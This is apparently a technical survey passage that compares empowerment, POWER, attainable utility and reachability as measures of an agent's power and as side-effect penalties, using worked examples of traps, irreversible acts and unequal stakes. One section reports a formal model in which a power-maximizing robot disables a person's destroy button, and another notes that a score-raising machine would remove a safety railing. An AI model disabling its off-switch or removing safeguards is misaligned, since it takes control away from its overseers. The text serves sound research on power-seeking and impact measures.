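Chance can also leave only some outcomes informative about the agent's choice. Take the four targets with a hit rate of 0.55 again, but suppose that every miss now leads to the same fifth outcome, whichever lever the agent pulled. An observer who sees a target knows which lever it was, but one who sees the fifth outcome learns nothing about it. Empowerment is therefore $0.55 \times 2 = 1.1$ bits, up from 0.29 and now higher than for the sure pair, although the agent misses just as often as before. Average attainable utility rises only from 0.62 to 0.665, still just below the sure pair's 0.667. It rises because a miss is now worth 0.5 on average instead of 0.4, the average reward of the three targets the agent didn't choose.

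In general, empowerment falls when the outcome leaves doubt about which action the agent took, whether or not the agent got what it wanted. Average attainable utility falls when chance decides between outcomes with different rewards, even if the outcome shows exactly which action the agent took. Neither effect in itself lowers total reachability. Total reachability is the sum of the best chances of getting each outcome, so a few good chances can give the same total as many poor ones. It also doesn't depend on how likely the agent's other actions are to produce the same outcome. That is why the menus $[0.25, 0.75]$ and $[0, 0.5]$ have the same total reachability, although the second has more empowerment.

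### Noise as overlap

Salge and colleagues also explain noise as overlap between outcomes, and argue that empowerment needs some overlap if the world is continuous. Suppose an agent can choose any real number between 0 and 1, and its sensor reports that number exactly. The digits of a real number can hold any amount of information, so the channel's capacity is infinite. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of actions, capacity is finite, but almost every state gets the maximum score because no two actions lead to exactly the same place. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations of deterministic systems, and interpret this noise as the limited precision of the agent's actions or sensors. Average attainable utility can't become infinite in this way if rewards are bounded, because no choice can be worth more than the highest reward.

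With normally distributed noise of variance $N$, and a limit $P$ on the variance that the agent's actions can give to the outcome, the capacity in one dimension is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right).$$

An agent whose effect has 15 times the variance of the noise therefore has 2 bits of empowerment. Noise also makes empowerment depend on how far apart outcomes are. Salge and colleagues describe a method that saves computation by keeping only the action sequences that contribute most to empowerment. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells are as good as two that end far apart, but with a little noise the method favours the distant pair because their outcomes overlap less.

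*C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe control of mobile machines, argues that the amount of noise does not affect how states rank by empowerment if the noise is the same everywhere, because it subtracts the same constant from every state's empowerment. But the derivation leaves out the effect of the noise on the overall spread of outcomes. This omission is reasonable only when the noise is small compared with the distances the agent can move.

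Suppose one position lets an agent move to any point on a one-metre line, and another lets it jump to either of two points ten metres apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre, the agent's empowerment is at least 4.6 bits in the first position and 1 bit in the second. If the standard deviation is one metre, the ranking reverses, because empowerment falls to at most 0.16 bits in the first position and stays at almost exactly 1 bit in the second. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum when they changed the limit on the motor's power. Channel capacity depends on the ratio of power to noise, so raising the noise has the same effect as weakening the motor.

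Some apparent noise is only the agent's ignorance. If an agent's model lumps together situations in which the same action has different effects, the outcomes of different actions can overlap in that model when they wouldn't in a better one. Salge and colleagues point out that this lowers the empowerment the agent calculates for itself, and they leave open how it could tell a truly random state from one it doesn't yet understand. The same mistake affects the other measures. In the two rooms where the same button turns the lamp opposite colours, an agent that doesn't know which room it is in has 0 bits of empowerment, a total reachability of only 1 and an average attainable utility of 0.5. Once it learns which room it is in, it has the sure pair.

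### Merging outcomes

All these scores depend on what counts as a separate outcome. If a sensor starts reporting two outcomes as one, empowerment cannot rise. An observer can compute the merged readings from the original ones, so the merged readings cannot provide more information about the action, however the agent chooses it. For the same reason, leaving the pushable box out of the sensor lowered empowerment near the box. Total reachability cannot rise either, because the best chance of getting either outcome is at most the sum of the best chances of getting each.

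Merging outcomes can raise average attainable utility. If we merge A with B and C with D on the menu of two coin tosses, the menu becomes the sure pair. Empowerment stays at 1 bit and total reachability at 2, but average attainable utility rises from 0.617 to 0.667, although the levers work as before. The increase comes from the rule that every outcome has its own independent uniform reward. Before the merger, each lever was worth the average of two rewards, and afterwards it is worth a single one. If each merged outcome's reward were instead the average of the two old rewards, average attainable utility would stay at 0.617.

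Which score is right depends on whether the coin decides anything that matters. If A and B are two shades of red that nobody can tell apart, counting them separately understates what the agent can do. But merging them would treat a gamble as a sure outcome if A were a prize and B a fine. Merging can also lower average attainable utility when the agent could have chosen between the merged outcomes. For example, merging four outcomes the agent can reach with certainty into two lowers average attainable utility from 0.8 to 0.667 and empowerment from 2 bits to 1.

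Ji and colleagues use a reward distribution whose variance grows with the number of outcomes, and this removes the effect for the coin tosses. On their scale, the expected reward of the better lever is 0.80 under either description. The two scores match because each merger combines the same number of equally likely outcomes. The score would change if we merged A with B but left C and D separate.

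Merging never raises the empowerment of any state, but it can change which state has the most. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with a sensor that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, a step left gives a reading of 1 and a step right gives 2, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, both steps give a reading of 1, so it has none. With exact readings, the two positions would have equal empowerment. The difference is real if the agent perceives the world this coarsely, but an artefact if a programmer added the rounding to simplify the calculation.

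## Worked cases with irreversible actions and traps

Every outcome on a menu is permanent, so a menu can't represent the difference between a room the agent chooses to stay in and a hole it can't climb out of. To see that difference, we need worlds where the agent can lose options it would otherwise have kept.

### Inside a trap

A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave. In a single-state trap, all actions have the same result, so empowerment is 0 bits at every horizon. Total reachability is 1 because the agent can reach only its current state. But POWER under independent uniform rewards is still 1/2.

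Turner and colleagues compare a trap with the two states from their left-and-right example, where an agent on the right can stay in either of two states and an agent on the left must return from the second one immediately. At $\gamma = 0.9$:

| State | POWER | Discounted empowerment (bits) | Total reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| Right | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1.9 |

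On the right, the agent gets the better of two uniform rewards at every step, which averages 2/3. On the left, it can get the better reward only on every other step, and in between it is always back where it started, with an average reward of 1/2. Its POWER is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{2}.$$

When $\gamma$ is near 0, an agent has almost as much POWER on the left as on the right, because only the next step matters. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, POWER on the left falls to 7/12.

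No state can have less POWER than a trap under these rewards, because even an agent that ignores its goal gets 1/2 on average. A trap also has the lowest possible empowerment and total reachability, so all three measures rank it lowest. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), conjectures that in a deterministic world containing a trap, a function of $n$-step empowerment is a lower bound on POWER. The idea is that the agent can pick the best state it can reach at step $n$ and will get at least an average reward at the other steps. The bound is exact inside a trap but loose elsewhere, because a single step has little weight. With four reachable states, $n = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is only $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.53$.

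Whether a state is a trap can depend on who else is around. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines terminal states relative to the agent: an outsider may be able to repair a broken robot, but the robot can do nothing to make that happen. Outside help affects the measures differently. Suppose a guard moves a prisoner every morning to one of four cells, chosen at random. The prisoner has 0 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 1/2, the same values as in a trap. But the prisoner will eventually be in every cell, so undiscounted total reachability is 4, the same as for a free person who can walk between the cells.

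*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) objects that reachability measures stay the same if a machine takes over someone's influence but the same states remain accessible, while empowerment falls. Discounting helps a little, because the prisoner has to wait for the right morning. At $\gamma = 0.9$, total reachability is 3.08 for the prisoner and 3.7 for the free person.

### Beside a trap

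Suppose an agent can choose any of three safe outcomes, and then someone digs a pit it can jump into. The pit adds a fourth option, so empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2 bits, average attainable utility from 0.75 to 0.8, and total reachability from 3 to 4. Attainable utility rises because the pit has the highest reward of the four outcomes for a quarter of all goals, and an agent with one of those goals would jump.

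The share of goals that favour the trap shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the game stays in its final state forever if the player is caught, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states or loops and remain there. Staying alive is therefore better for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

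An agent that seeks a high score won't jump into the pit, but it may want to stand next to it. Suppose the safe outcomes are rooms A, B and C, the agent can stay in any of them or move between them in one step, and the pit is accessible only from A. At $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Position | One-step empowerment (bits) | POWER | Total reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, beside the pit | 2 | 0.800 | 3.70 |
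| B or C | 1.58 | 0.791 | 3.61 |
| In the pit | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

All three measures are highest at the edge of a trap. Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with the agent's death, and say that maximizing empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. The simulation in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) shows this drive in an agent that receives no penalty for dying. The agent lives in a world of blocks with a stream of lava. It never touches the lava, but to build a bridge, it picks up a block one step from the stream and places it across.

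A longer horizon doesn't necessarily lower empowerment next to a trap. In a three-state example by Jung and colleagues, one state is a trap, and the agent has two actions in the state beside it. Empowerment there is 1 bit at every horizon from one to five steps. If the agent chose all action sequences equally often, the effective number of outcomes would fall from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because most sequences end in the trap. These figures are what we would expect if only one of the 32 five-step sequences avoided it. Empowerment doesn't reflect how few sequences are safe, because channel capacity allows the agent to use the safe one half the time.

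The scores fall if the agent can't avoid the risk. Suppose the agent can no longer choose the pit, but every action lands it there with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to the safe outcome the agent chose. Empowerment is $0.7 \times \log_2 3 = 1.11$ bits, because an observer who sees the agent in the pit learns nothing about which action it took. Average attainable utility is $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.675$, and total reachability is $3 \times 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.4$.

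If the risk recurs, the measures can move in different directions. Suppose the agent chooses one of the three rooms at each step but has a 1% chance of falling into the pit instead, so that it eventually falls. POWER is 0.727 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.624 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.523 at $\gamma = 0.999$, compared with 0.75 without the pit. One-step empowerment barely changes, at 1.57 bits, but hundred-step empowerment drops to 0.58 bits. Undiscounted total reachability rises from 3 without the pit to 3.98, because the agent can still visit each room with near certainty before it falls, and the pit counts as one more state reached.

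### Is it a flaw to count the pit as an option?

Under uniform rewards, the pit counts as no worse than any other state. This is defensible as a description of power, because someone at the edge of a cliff can jump, and so can do strictly more than someone who can't. People also want some permanent states, such as having finished a job. An agent inside the pit still scores low because it has lost its later options.

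Counting access to the pit as power is harder to defend if a machine uses the score to decide how to treat people. A railing that blocks the pit lowers all three scores, so a machine that tried to raise them would have a reason to remove it. This is true even if one move in ten goes astray and ends at random in one of the places the person wasn't aiming for. Adding the pit to the three safe outcomes still raises empowerment from 1.02 to 1.37 bits, average attainable utility from 0.71 to 0.76 and total reachability from 2.7 to 3.6, although the person now sometimes falls in by accident.

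With attainable utility, we can fix this by changing the goal distribution. If the pit always has a reward of 0, the score is 0.75 when the agent can avoid the pit, all of it from the safe outcomes, and 0.525 when the agent falls in 30% of the time. With reachability, we can leave the pit off the list of targets, which gives scores of 3 and 2.1 for the same two cases. The formula for empowerment has no term for excluding an outcome or giving it a lower value. The closest substitute would be a sensor that reports the pit and one of the rooms as the same outcome, but then falling in would count as reaching that room.

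The problem is the assumption that people are as likely to want the pit as anything else. Attainable utility doesn't require that assumption, but correcting it means deciding in advance which states are pits, and uniform rewards were attractive because they avoided such decisions.

### Swapping one option for another

An irreversible action that makes one state unreachable and another reachable can leave an agent with as many options as before, and so with the same empowerment. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues rejected penalizing reductions in empowerment as a way to prevent side effects. In their example, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and replaces it with a vase, which will break when it reaches the end. Losing the vase may not reduce the agent's empowerment, so the agent may not be penalized.

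Suppose an agent can choose any of outcomes 1 to 4 out of eight. If an action replaces outcome 4 with outcome 5 and leaves the other three available, empowerment stays at 2 bits, but relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/8 for the loss of outcome 4.

Whether attainable utility registers the swap depends on when we take the average. Average attainable utility under independent uniform rewards is 0.8 both before and after, so a penalty on its decline would also miss the swap. The attainable utility penalty instead takes the difference for each goal before averaging, which gives

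$$2 \times \frac{5}{6} - 2 \times \frac{4}{5} = \frac{1}{15},$$

or about 0.067. Reachability works the same way. Total reachability is 4 before and after, and relative reachability detects the change only because it compares the outcomes one by one. What matters is therefore whether the comparison comes before or after the averaging, and any of these measures misses the swap if it first reduces each situation to a single number.

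Even the goal-by-goal penalty can be weak. For three goals in five, one of outcomes 1 to 3 is better than both 4 and 5, so swapping 4 for 5 makes no difference. If the agent can reach 100 of 101 outcomes and swaps one of them for the missing one, the attainable utility penalty is 0.0002, about a fiftieth of the relative reachability penalty of 0.0099. A designer who uses only a few auxiliary goals may get no penalty if none of them depends on the swapped outcomes. Indicator goals, one for each outcome, avoid this. In the example with eight outcomes, they give a penalty of 2/8, because the absolute difference counts both the loss of outcome 4 and the gain of outcome 5.

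It may be correct for a measure of power to stay the same when an agent swaps one set of options for an equally good one. Someone who moves between two cities with equally good opportunities hasn't necessarily lost power, although almost everything within reach is different. The swap argument shows that a measure of power is a poor measure of damage, but it doesn't show that empowerment measures power badly.

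### One broken vase or a hundred

A simpler penalty asks only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state $s'$:

$$1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s; s').$$

Krakovna and colleagues object that this measure, which they call unreachability, ignores how much damage an agent does. If the baseline state has a hundred intact vases, breaking one makes that state unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking the other 99 adds nothing. Naiff and Goel note that unreachability resembles the attainable utility penalty with a single goal, being in the baseline state. Once that goal is impossible, further damage can't make it less attainable.

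Penalizing an agent for making its starting state unreachable works poorly when the task itself requires an irreversible act. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, so the penalty gives it no reason to be careful with anything else in the kitchen. In Krakovna and colleagues' Box environment, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner permanently, and the longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, so the unreachability penalty is the same for both and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives the shorter route a higher penalty because a box stuck in the corner makes more states unreachable.

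The relative reachability penalty does increase with each broken vase, but very unevenly. A hundred vases, each intact or broken, have $2^{100}$ possible arrangements, and each broken vase halves the number that the agent can still bring about. The table shows the penalties for unreachability and relative reachability and the losses in empowerment and attainable utility, all without discounting. Empowerment is calculated over a horizon of at least a hundred steps, and attainable utility uses a reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution for each arrangement.

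| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Loss of empowerment (bits) | Loss of average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.000 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.000 | 90 | 0.001 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.000 | 99 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 100 | 0.500 |

With relative reachability, the first vase accounts for half of the maximum penalty and the last ninety together for less than a thousandth. Average attainable utility has the opposite problem. An agent with 1,024 arrangements left can almost always find one it likes nearly as much as the best of the original $2^{100}$, so the first ninety vases hardly count. Only empowerment weights every vase equally, but it was also the measure that did not detect the swap.

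The attainable utility result again depends on the choice of goals. With one auxiliary goal for each vase, worth 1 if that vase is intact at the end and 0 otherwise, the average loss is 0.01 per vase. But a designer who can list the vases has already specified what the agent should protect, and a general penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Asking before an irreversible act

Heitzig and Potham show that a robot maximizing their measure of human power would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, in case the person gave it by mistake. In their model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and doing either one ends the process. At each step the person says the wrong thing with probability $\epsilon$. The robot commits in advance to obeying only after an order and $k-1$ confirmations. If these don't all agree, the person starts again.

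A round ends with the right act with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$, and with the wrong one with probability $\epsilon^k$, since the person has to make the same mistake every time. Otherwise there is another round. If $q_k$ is the probability of another round, the person's capability for either goal is

$$\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k q_k}, \qquad q_k = 1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k.$$

More confirmations make a fatal mistake less likely but take more time. At $\gamma = 0.99$:

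| Error rate | Obey at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.445 |

At an error rate of 10%, the robot does best by asking once. At 1%, obeying immediately is very slightly better. Obeying immediately is also better at 50%, because the person's answers then contain no information.

The result depends on the act being irreversible. If the person could undo a wrong act by giving the order again, obeying at once would give a capability of 0.989 at a 10% error rate, compared with 0.976 for one confirmation. Heitzig and Potham also argue informally that delaying an irreversible act lets the person control the decision for longer. Their formal result doesn't use this argument, because it assumes a robot whose objective counts only the person's power immediately after the robot makes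 the commitment.

Permanence also affects how the robot treats its off-switches. In another of their models, a person can pause the robot or destroy it, and the robot can disable either button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or would lose too much power without the robot's help.

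Heitzig and Potham say that an empowerment maximizer would have no reason to ask for confirmation. Channel capacity doesn't account for the person's slips, so empowerment is 1 bit however many confirmations the robot requires. If the measure discounts delay, obeying at once is best.

But this contrast depends on where mistakes enter the model. If they are noise in the channel between what the person intends and what the robot does, like the fault in the lamp, they reduce empowerment too. At a 10% error rate, the channel capacity from intention to final act is 0.531 bits with no confirmation, 0.905 with one and 0.985 with two. An empowerment maximizer with this model would ask for confirmation and, without a discount, would always prefer another confirmation.

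## Worked cases with unequal stakes

An empowerment maximizer that models a person's mistakes would ask for confirmation before carrying out a fatal order. But it would take the same care over the choice of colour for a wall, because channel capacity doesn't depend on how much a choice matters.

Suppose a decorator can hang any of $2^{20}$ (about a million) wallpaper patterns, while a doctor can decide only whether a patient lives or dies. Each choice always produces the chosen outcome. All rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, between 0 and 0.001 for each pattern and between 0 and 1 for each of the doctor's two outcomes.

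| Measure | Decorator | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 20 | 1 |
| Total reachability | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| Average attainable utility | 0.001 | 0.667 |
| Average gain over a fixed default | 0.0005 | 0.167 |

The last row gives the value of being able to choose. A pattern picked before anyone knows the goal is worth 0.0005 on average, and the best of a million is worth almost exactly 0.001, so the decorator gains about 0.0005 by choosing. The doctor gains $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$. Adding patterns can't raise the decorator's gain to the doctor's, because it never exceeds half the range of the rewards. The two gains would be equal only if a pattern could be worth as much as 1/3.

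The problem is just as clear when one person makes both choices and has 21 bits of empowerment. Losing the decision about the patient reduces empowerment by 1 bit, and so does losing half the wallpaper options. If the rewards from the two choices are added together, average attainable utility falls by 0.167 in the first case and by about a billionth in the second.

Average attainable utility is higher for the doctor only because the goal distribution already gives patterns little weight. If every outcome's reward were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the decorator would score 0.999999 and the doctor would still score 0.667.

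### Many bits in a small space

Ji and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be unlimited, even though they also prove a lower bound on the reward an empowered agent can expect in a finite world with equally variable rewards. In their construction, an agent has $K$ skills, each of which takes it in one step to a different target, where it stays. At the random stopping time, the agent is still at the start with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case its position gives no information about the skill. Otherwise it is at a target, and its position identifies the skill. Empowerment is therefore $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, wherever the targets are.

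Now suppose all the targets lie inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. For any reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$, because two targets are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. If distances are in metres, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million targets lie in a ball of radius one millimetre, the agent has 18 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill can change its average reward by at most 0.0018.

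In a continuous space, the ball has room for infinitely many targets, and $\gamma \log_2 K$ grows without bound as the agent gets more skills. Empowerment is therefore infinite, as it was for the agent that could choose any real number between 0 and 1, but the limit of 0.0018 doesn't change.

Noise makes empowerment finite again, but empowerment still doesn't measure how much an agent's choice can change its reward. With one centimetre of noise, the agent on the one-metre line had at least 4.6 bits of empowerment, and the agent that could jump to either of two points ten metres apart had only 1 bit. But the first agent's choice can change its reward by at most 1, and the second's can change it by 10. A designer could match the noise to the distances over which reward changes noticeably, but would have to know those distances first.

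The construction depends on rewards being smooth. That is reasonable for a robot's position, since a millimetre rarely matters, but less so for a keypad, where one wrong digit can decide whether a door opens. The floor in finite worlds relies on the opposite assumption, that the rewards of neighbouring states are unrelated.

### Uneven goals in a finite world

Finite worlds have the same problem if rewards vary more in some directions than in others. A direction is a weighted combination of the states' rewards, such as the difference between two of them. Ji and colleagues show that their floor must then be multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance in the least variable direction, scaled to equal 1 when all directions vary equally.

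This correction is very pessimistic. If a single state always has reward 0, then $\lambda = 0$ and the floor disappears for every agent in that world, even a doctor whose choice matters as much as before. So a low floor is no evidence that an agent's gain is small.

A second construction, again with $K$ skills and targets, makes the gain exactly zero. The skills differ only in which target they lead to, and all of them spend the same share of time at the start and the same share at targets. There is therefore at least one direction in which changing the reward affects every skill's return equally, and Ji and colleagues put all the variance there. For example, all the targets could share one reward, which is sometimes high and sometimes low. Every skill then earns the same amount whatever the reward turns out to be, while empowerment is still $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits. The total variance can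 be as large as we like. Similarly, a tenant who loves or hates wallpaper in general, but doesn't care about the pattern, gains nothing from being able to choose among a million patterns.

### Reward without control

Oberman's objection that POWER counts luck as well as steering is strongest for a state that gives a high reward whatever the agent does. Suppose a prisoner can never leave a cell that has a reward of 0.9 under every goal. The prisoner's POWER is 0.9, compared with 0.667 for the doctor, although the prisoner has no choices.

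Turner and colleagues subtract only the present step's reward when they define POWER, so the subtraction doesn't prevent this. The prisoner has no more control over the later steps than over the present one, and the rewards there still average 0.9.

A natural correction is to subtract everything the agent would get from a default policy $\pi_0$, chosen without knowing the goal:

$$G(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi_0}(s)\right].$$

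The present reward appears in both terms, so it cancels. The doctor now scores 0.167, and the prisoner scores 0 because the default policy earns as much as the best one.

Like subtracting the present reward, this correction can change how states rank only when some states have a higher expected reward than others, as is usual when stakes are unequal.

In those cases, however, the result depends on the default. Under independent uniform rewards, half of all goals favour the patient's death. Suppose instead that every goal gives 1 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise. The doctor's gain is then 0 if the default is to save the patient, 1 if it is to let the patient die, and 0.5 if it is to toss a coin.

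A default that changes with the menu can also violate the dominance order. Suppose the doctor's default is to pick an option at random, and a second drug becomes available that would also save the patient. A random pick now saves the patient two times in three, so the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the doctor has lost no options. Using the same default policy for both menus avoids this, but someone still has to choose that policy.

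We can avoid needing a default by scoring the difference between the best and worst results the agent could achieve for each goal. The prisoner scores 0, and the doctor scores 1 if every goal favours life. With the original rewards, the doctor scores 0.333 and the decorator 0.001. Adding options never lowers this score, because it can't lower the best result or raise the worst.

This difference is still a form of attainable utility. The worst result for a goal is the negative of the best result for its exact opposite, so the score is twice the average attainable utility when each goal and its opposite are equally likely. The normally distributed rewards that Ji and colleagues use already have this symmetry.

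The drawback is that the ability to kill a patient whom everyone wants to save counts as power. Oberman accepts a similar consequence when measuring an adviser's power, arguing that a measure of threat should include the capacity to destroy. Oberman's measure is the largest total variation distance between the default occupancy and any occupancy the adviser can bring about. The total variation distance between two occupancies is the largest difference in the share of time they give to any set of states and actions.

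The measure removes the effect of luck but ignores stakes. If the person always follows the advice, an adviser who can replace one wallpaper with another and an adviser who can have a patient killed both get the maximum score of 1. Oberman acknowledges that total variation cannot distinguish a minor displacement from a catastrophic one of the same size, and that doing so would require distances between states, which the model doesn't supply.

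### Giving some states more weight

The state weights that Krakovna and colleagues propose could make reachability reflect importance, but the obvious weights still rank the decorator above the doctor. If each pattern has a weight of 0.001 and each of the doctor's outcomes has a weight of 1, the decorator's total is 1,049 and the doctor's is 2. This happens because every pattern adds to the decorator's total, even though any one of them would do almost as well as another.

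The ranking reverses only if each pattern's weight is below two millionths. A weight that small makes sense if it combines how much a goal matters with how likely it is to be the goal, because a million patterns would share the probability that the goal is about wallpaper at all. People giving feedback on a single pattern's importance would have to account for the number of alternatives.

Weights are more limited when one person makes both choices, because each state then combines a wallpaper pattern with the patient's fate. Suppose the person can reach every combination and the weights add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the relative reachability penalty for losing half the patterns is 0.5, averaged over all possible halves. The penalty for losing the ability to save the patient is at most 1. So no set of weights can make that penalty more than twice the average penalty for losing half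 the patterns.

A single-state goal counts as missed if any detail is wrong, so someone who saves the patient but can't get the right wallpaper has failed. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by using sets of states as goals. A designer can then give a large weight to "the patient lives, whatever the wallpaper", but must first work out which details are irrelevant.

### Combining empowerment with a goal

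Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep channel capacity but restrict how the agent may use the channel. They maximize the mutual information between the next $h$ actions and the state that follows, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, A_1,\dots,A_h)\right] \geq \bar{Q}_s,$$

where $Q$ is the value, for a known goal, of taking those actions and then acting optimally. The threshold $\bar{Q}_s$ is the least the agent must earn on average from state $s$. Since they found no single rule for setting comparable thresholds in different states, they instead fix a trade-off parameter $\mu$, the same everywhere, which says how strongly value counts against information.

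In their 9-by-9 grid, each step away from the goal carries a penalty of 1, and one move in five slips sideways. With $\mu = 0$, the agent averages 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment, but the action sequences that achieve it incur a penalty 1.78 higher than the optimal ones. As $\mu$ grows, both numbers fall towards 0. At $\mu = 128$, only four squares still have about 0.4 bits, because several routes from them are equally good.

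This measures how much freedom an agent has left once it pursues its goal, not how much its choices matter. Suppose one person chooses both the wallpaper and a patient's fate, and the goal is for the patient to live. Without a threshold, empowerment is 21 bits, and the capacity-achieving choices kill the patient half the time. If the patient must survive with probability 0.99, empowerment falls to 20.08 bits, and if survival must be certain, it falls to 20. The constraint removes the important choice from the score but leaves the wallpaper choice intact. For a doctor who controls only the patient's fate, empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.08, and then to 0. The stakes affect the score only when the agent can't meet the threshold at all, for example because no action would save the patient.

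Catenacci Volpi and Polani use the quantity differently, to keep an agent prepared for a change of goal. Their policy weighs progress towards the present goal against the options that remain. In a grid where the shortest route leads through a narrow tunnel, the agent stops at the entrance when $\mu = 0.03$, goes one square in at 0.04, and reaches the goal at 0.17. They interpret the stopping as a refusal to commit. In another grid, they moved the goal to a random square after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 runs, an agent that had taken a longer route with more options did no worse than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better.

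The method of Leibfried and colleagues adds the two quantities instead, with a weight $\alpha$ on reward and $\beta$ on empowerment. For a one-shot choice among certain outcomes, ignoring anything that happens later, their optimal value reduces to

$$\beta \ln \sum_i e^{\alpha R_i/\beta},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$. If $\beta$ is close to 0, this is $\alpha$ times the best reward, and if $\alpha = 0$, it is $\beta$ times the empowerment in natural units.

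Suppose the reward is 1 if the patient lives, 0 if the patient dies, and at most 0.001 for any wallpaper. The doctor then scores higher than the decorator only if $\alpha/\beta$ is above about 13.9. With $2^{40}$ patterns, that threshold is about twice as high, so no fixed ratio keeps the doctor ahead for every number of trivial options. The reward term alone already ranks the doctor higher, so adding empowerment can only preserve that ranking or reverse it.

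Leibfried and colleagues added empowerment to help agents learn faster early in training, when their policies are still poor. They note that empowerment can conflict with reward if high rewards lie in states with little empowerment. Their method needs a reward function as well as a ratio, and a reward function, like the threshold on $Q$, describes one known goal. If the agent's goal is still unknown, a designer would need to specify a goal distribution by saying how likely each possible goal is and how much is at stake under it.

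## What simulations show

The menus and small worlds above show that the measures can disagree. Simulations could tell us more about how often they disagree in worlds that weren't designed to make them do so. Researchers have computed the measures in mazes, gridworlds (grids of cells that an agent moves through) and web browsers, but rarely more than two in the same environment.

### Empowerment and distance in mazes

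In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent in a 10-by-10 maze, where it could step in four directions or wait, and computed its five-step empowerment in every cell. In their review, Salge and colleagues give values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. Cells with more empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells.

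This correlation reflects distances in the maze more than anything specific to information. Because the maze is deterministic, five-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within five steps. Average distance and total reachability, which adds up $\gamma^d$ over cells at distance $d$, summarize the same step counts in other ways. The correlation does show that, in a fairly uniform maze, the number of nearby cells predicts how close a cell is to everything else.

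In 2008, Anthony and colleagues found the same relation in the grid with a pushable box, except when the box was too far away for the agent to reach within its horizon. They also studied random networks in which a few states have most of the connections. Salge and colleagues note that nobody has worked out in general when the relation holds.

Empowerment and average distance can rank cells differently even in a very simple world. In a world with two hubs, each with ten side cells, joined by a corridor four steps long, the middle of the corridor is on average closer to the other 24 cells than either hub is (2.75 steps against 2.92). But the middle has 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment and a hub has 3.58. With a horizon of five steps, their empowerment is equal, because the agent can reach all 25 cells from either place. In the maze, too, a long enough horizon gives every cell $\log_2 100 =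 6.64$ bits, so empowerment no longer distinguishes them.

### Three baselines for a penalty

The most systematic comparison tested penalties for side effects, not measures of power. Krakovna and colleagues combined three kinds of penalty (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with three baselines:

- Starting state: the state in which the episode began.
- Inaction: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
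- Stepwise inaction: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the vase is still intact in both the actual state and the baseline state when they are compared straight away. By the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine the agent doing nothing from each of the two states onward, and compare discounted averages over these futures. At $\gamma = 0.99$, steps from the second onward get 98% of the weight, so the agent receives almost the full penalty when it puts the vase down.

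A table-based learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each of four gridworlds, and the results were averaged over 20 random seeds. In each environment, each penalty was multiplied by eight strengths, from 0.1 to 300, and only the best-performing strength was kept. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour, and 0 means the unsafe behaviour that the environment tests for. A penalty that scored 0 therefore failed at every strength tested.

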